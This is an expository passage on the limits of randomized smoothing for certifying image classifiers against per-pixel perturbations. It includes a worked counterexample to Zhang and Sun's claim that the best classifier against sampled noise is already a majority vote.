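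Cohen and colleagues had hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other kinds of perturbation. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that no noise distribution can do much better for per-pixel changes if the guarantee must hold for every f. Such a guarantee requires the noise distributions before and after the adversary's move to overlap heavily. A per-pixel limit of c allows moves of length c√d in at least d/2 perpendicular directions. For the distributions to overlap after each of these moves, the noise needs a spread of order c√d in each of those directions, so its variance in almost every pixel must grow in proportion to d.

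*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for a wide class of noise distributions that treat each pixel independently. The largest per-pixel change that smoothing with such noise can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, and Gaussian noise achieves this rate.

Larger photographs tolerate more noise, which partly solves this problem. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels divides the noise by four, so an image four times as wide and high can tolerate about four times the σ. This would cancel the growth in √d, but only as long as the blocks contain no detail that the classifier needs.

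The limits also assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites work that obtains larger radii by also measuring how the vote shares change near the input. This takes more computation. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) describes one algorithm of this kind as 100 times slower.

### Is the best classifier already a vote?

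Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* that the best possible classifier against sampling is also safe from search within a smaller neighbourhood. Their score counts an input x as a success if the classifier labels x correctly and gives a different label to at most a share ρ of x's neighbourhood, where ρ is below one half. They claim that a classifier with the highest possible score gives each point the most common label in its neighbourhood. From this they conclude that every input within the ρ limit has some smaller neighbourhood in which the label never changes.

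A classifier with a small region of errors near an input can be a counterexample to both claims. Suppose the only input is the number 0, its correct label is "yes", and the noise shifts it by an amount drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. A classifier outputs "yes" between −0.95 and 0.95, except from 0.01 to 0.11, and "no" everywhere else. It errs on exactly 10% of draws, so it has a perfect score at ρ = 0.1. Yet it outputs "no" at 0.05, even though it outputs "yes" on 90% of the neighbourhood of that point. Its nearest error is 0.01 from the input, although the theorem would rule out any error within 0.8.

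The proof changes one point's label to the majority label and shows that the score at that point does not fall. The proof does not rule out other classifiers with an equally good score. It also keeps all the neighbours' labels fixed, whereas a vote changes many labels at once. In the example, the region from 0.01 to 0.11 adds "no" votes on both sides of the input, so the majority vote is "no" beyond 0.85 in either direction. The failure probability at 0 rises from 10% to 15%, and the score falls from perfect to zero.

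Voting usually helps in practice. Zhang and Sun tested it with three training methods on four datasets with ρ = 0.1, and the score rose in all 12 cases, by 1.6 points on average. On CIFAR-10, where the noise changed each pixel by at most 2 levels, voting raised the score from 76.1% to 81.4% for a network trained with data augmentation, but only from 90.6% to 90.8% for one trained with CVaR.

The claim about full robustness becomes correct if the classifier agrees with the majority of its own neighbourhood at every point. Like the "r-nice" condition of Raman and colleagues, this rules out isolated errors. If the classifier labels at least 90% of the neighbourhood of x "yes", any point it labels "no" must have a neighbourhood that is at most 50% "yes". Nearby points have overlapping neighbourhoods, so the share of "yes" labels cannot fall from 90% to 50% over a very short distance. Ahmadi and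 colleagues use the same kind of overlap to show that a low loss under Gaussian noise around x implies a low loss under noise around a nearby point. The argument also applies to the majority vote of any classifier over a neighbourhood, so it is a form of randomised smoothing.

The protected neighbourhood is tiny, however. For uniform noise of up to ε per pixel, Zhang and Sun give its radius as

ε(1 − (2ρ)^(1/d)).

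In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this radius is about a thousandth of a brightness level, far less than the smallest possible change to a digital image. Even this radius depends on the assumption that the nearest error lies halfway between two robust inputs with different labels. Without that assumption, the overlap argument gives a radius about a third smaller. Gaussian noise with the same variance in each pixel would protect a radius about 40 times as large as that smaller one, though still well below one level. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that, for uniform noise of this kind, the certifiable per-pixel change shrinks at least as fast as 1/d.

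Zhang and Sun use the smaller neighbourhood mainly to bound the best possible score. Some error is unavoidable when the same input can have different correct labels, as with a photograph too blurry to tell a cat from a dog. The lowest possible error rate, called the Bayes error, is higher if the classifier must also resist perturbations. They state that the best possible score against sampling is no higher than the best possible score against search within the smaller neighbourhood.

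This bound holds even though the claim about voting fails. Two robust inputs with different labels must be at least twice the radius in the formula apart, because their neighbourhoods cannot overlap too much. A new classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest robust input therefore resists every perturbation of those inputs shorter than that radius. The original classifier may still have errors right beside them.

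The bound rises with ρ and lies between the best worst-case accuracy and the best ordinary accuracy. On the two image datasets, Zhang and Sun estimate that the bound is close to the best ordinary accuracy and more than 27 points above the best worst-case accuracy. On an artificial dataset with finely interwoven classes, it is more than 20 points below the best ordinary accuracy.

Zhang and Sun also report that CVaR training comes within 0.2 points of the bound on CIFAR-10, which puts the bound at roughly 91%. That estimate is probably too low. The ordinary ResNet-18 in *PRBench* classifies 94.9% of test images correctly, and for 95% of those, noise nearly four times as strong as Zhang and Sun's causes errors in at most 10% of samples. Its score by their definition is therefore 90.2%, and it should be higher under their weaker noise.
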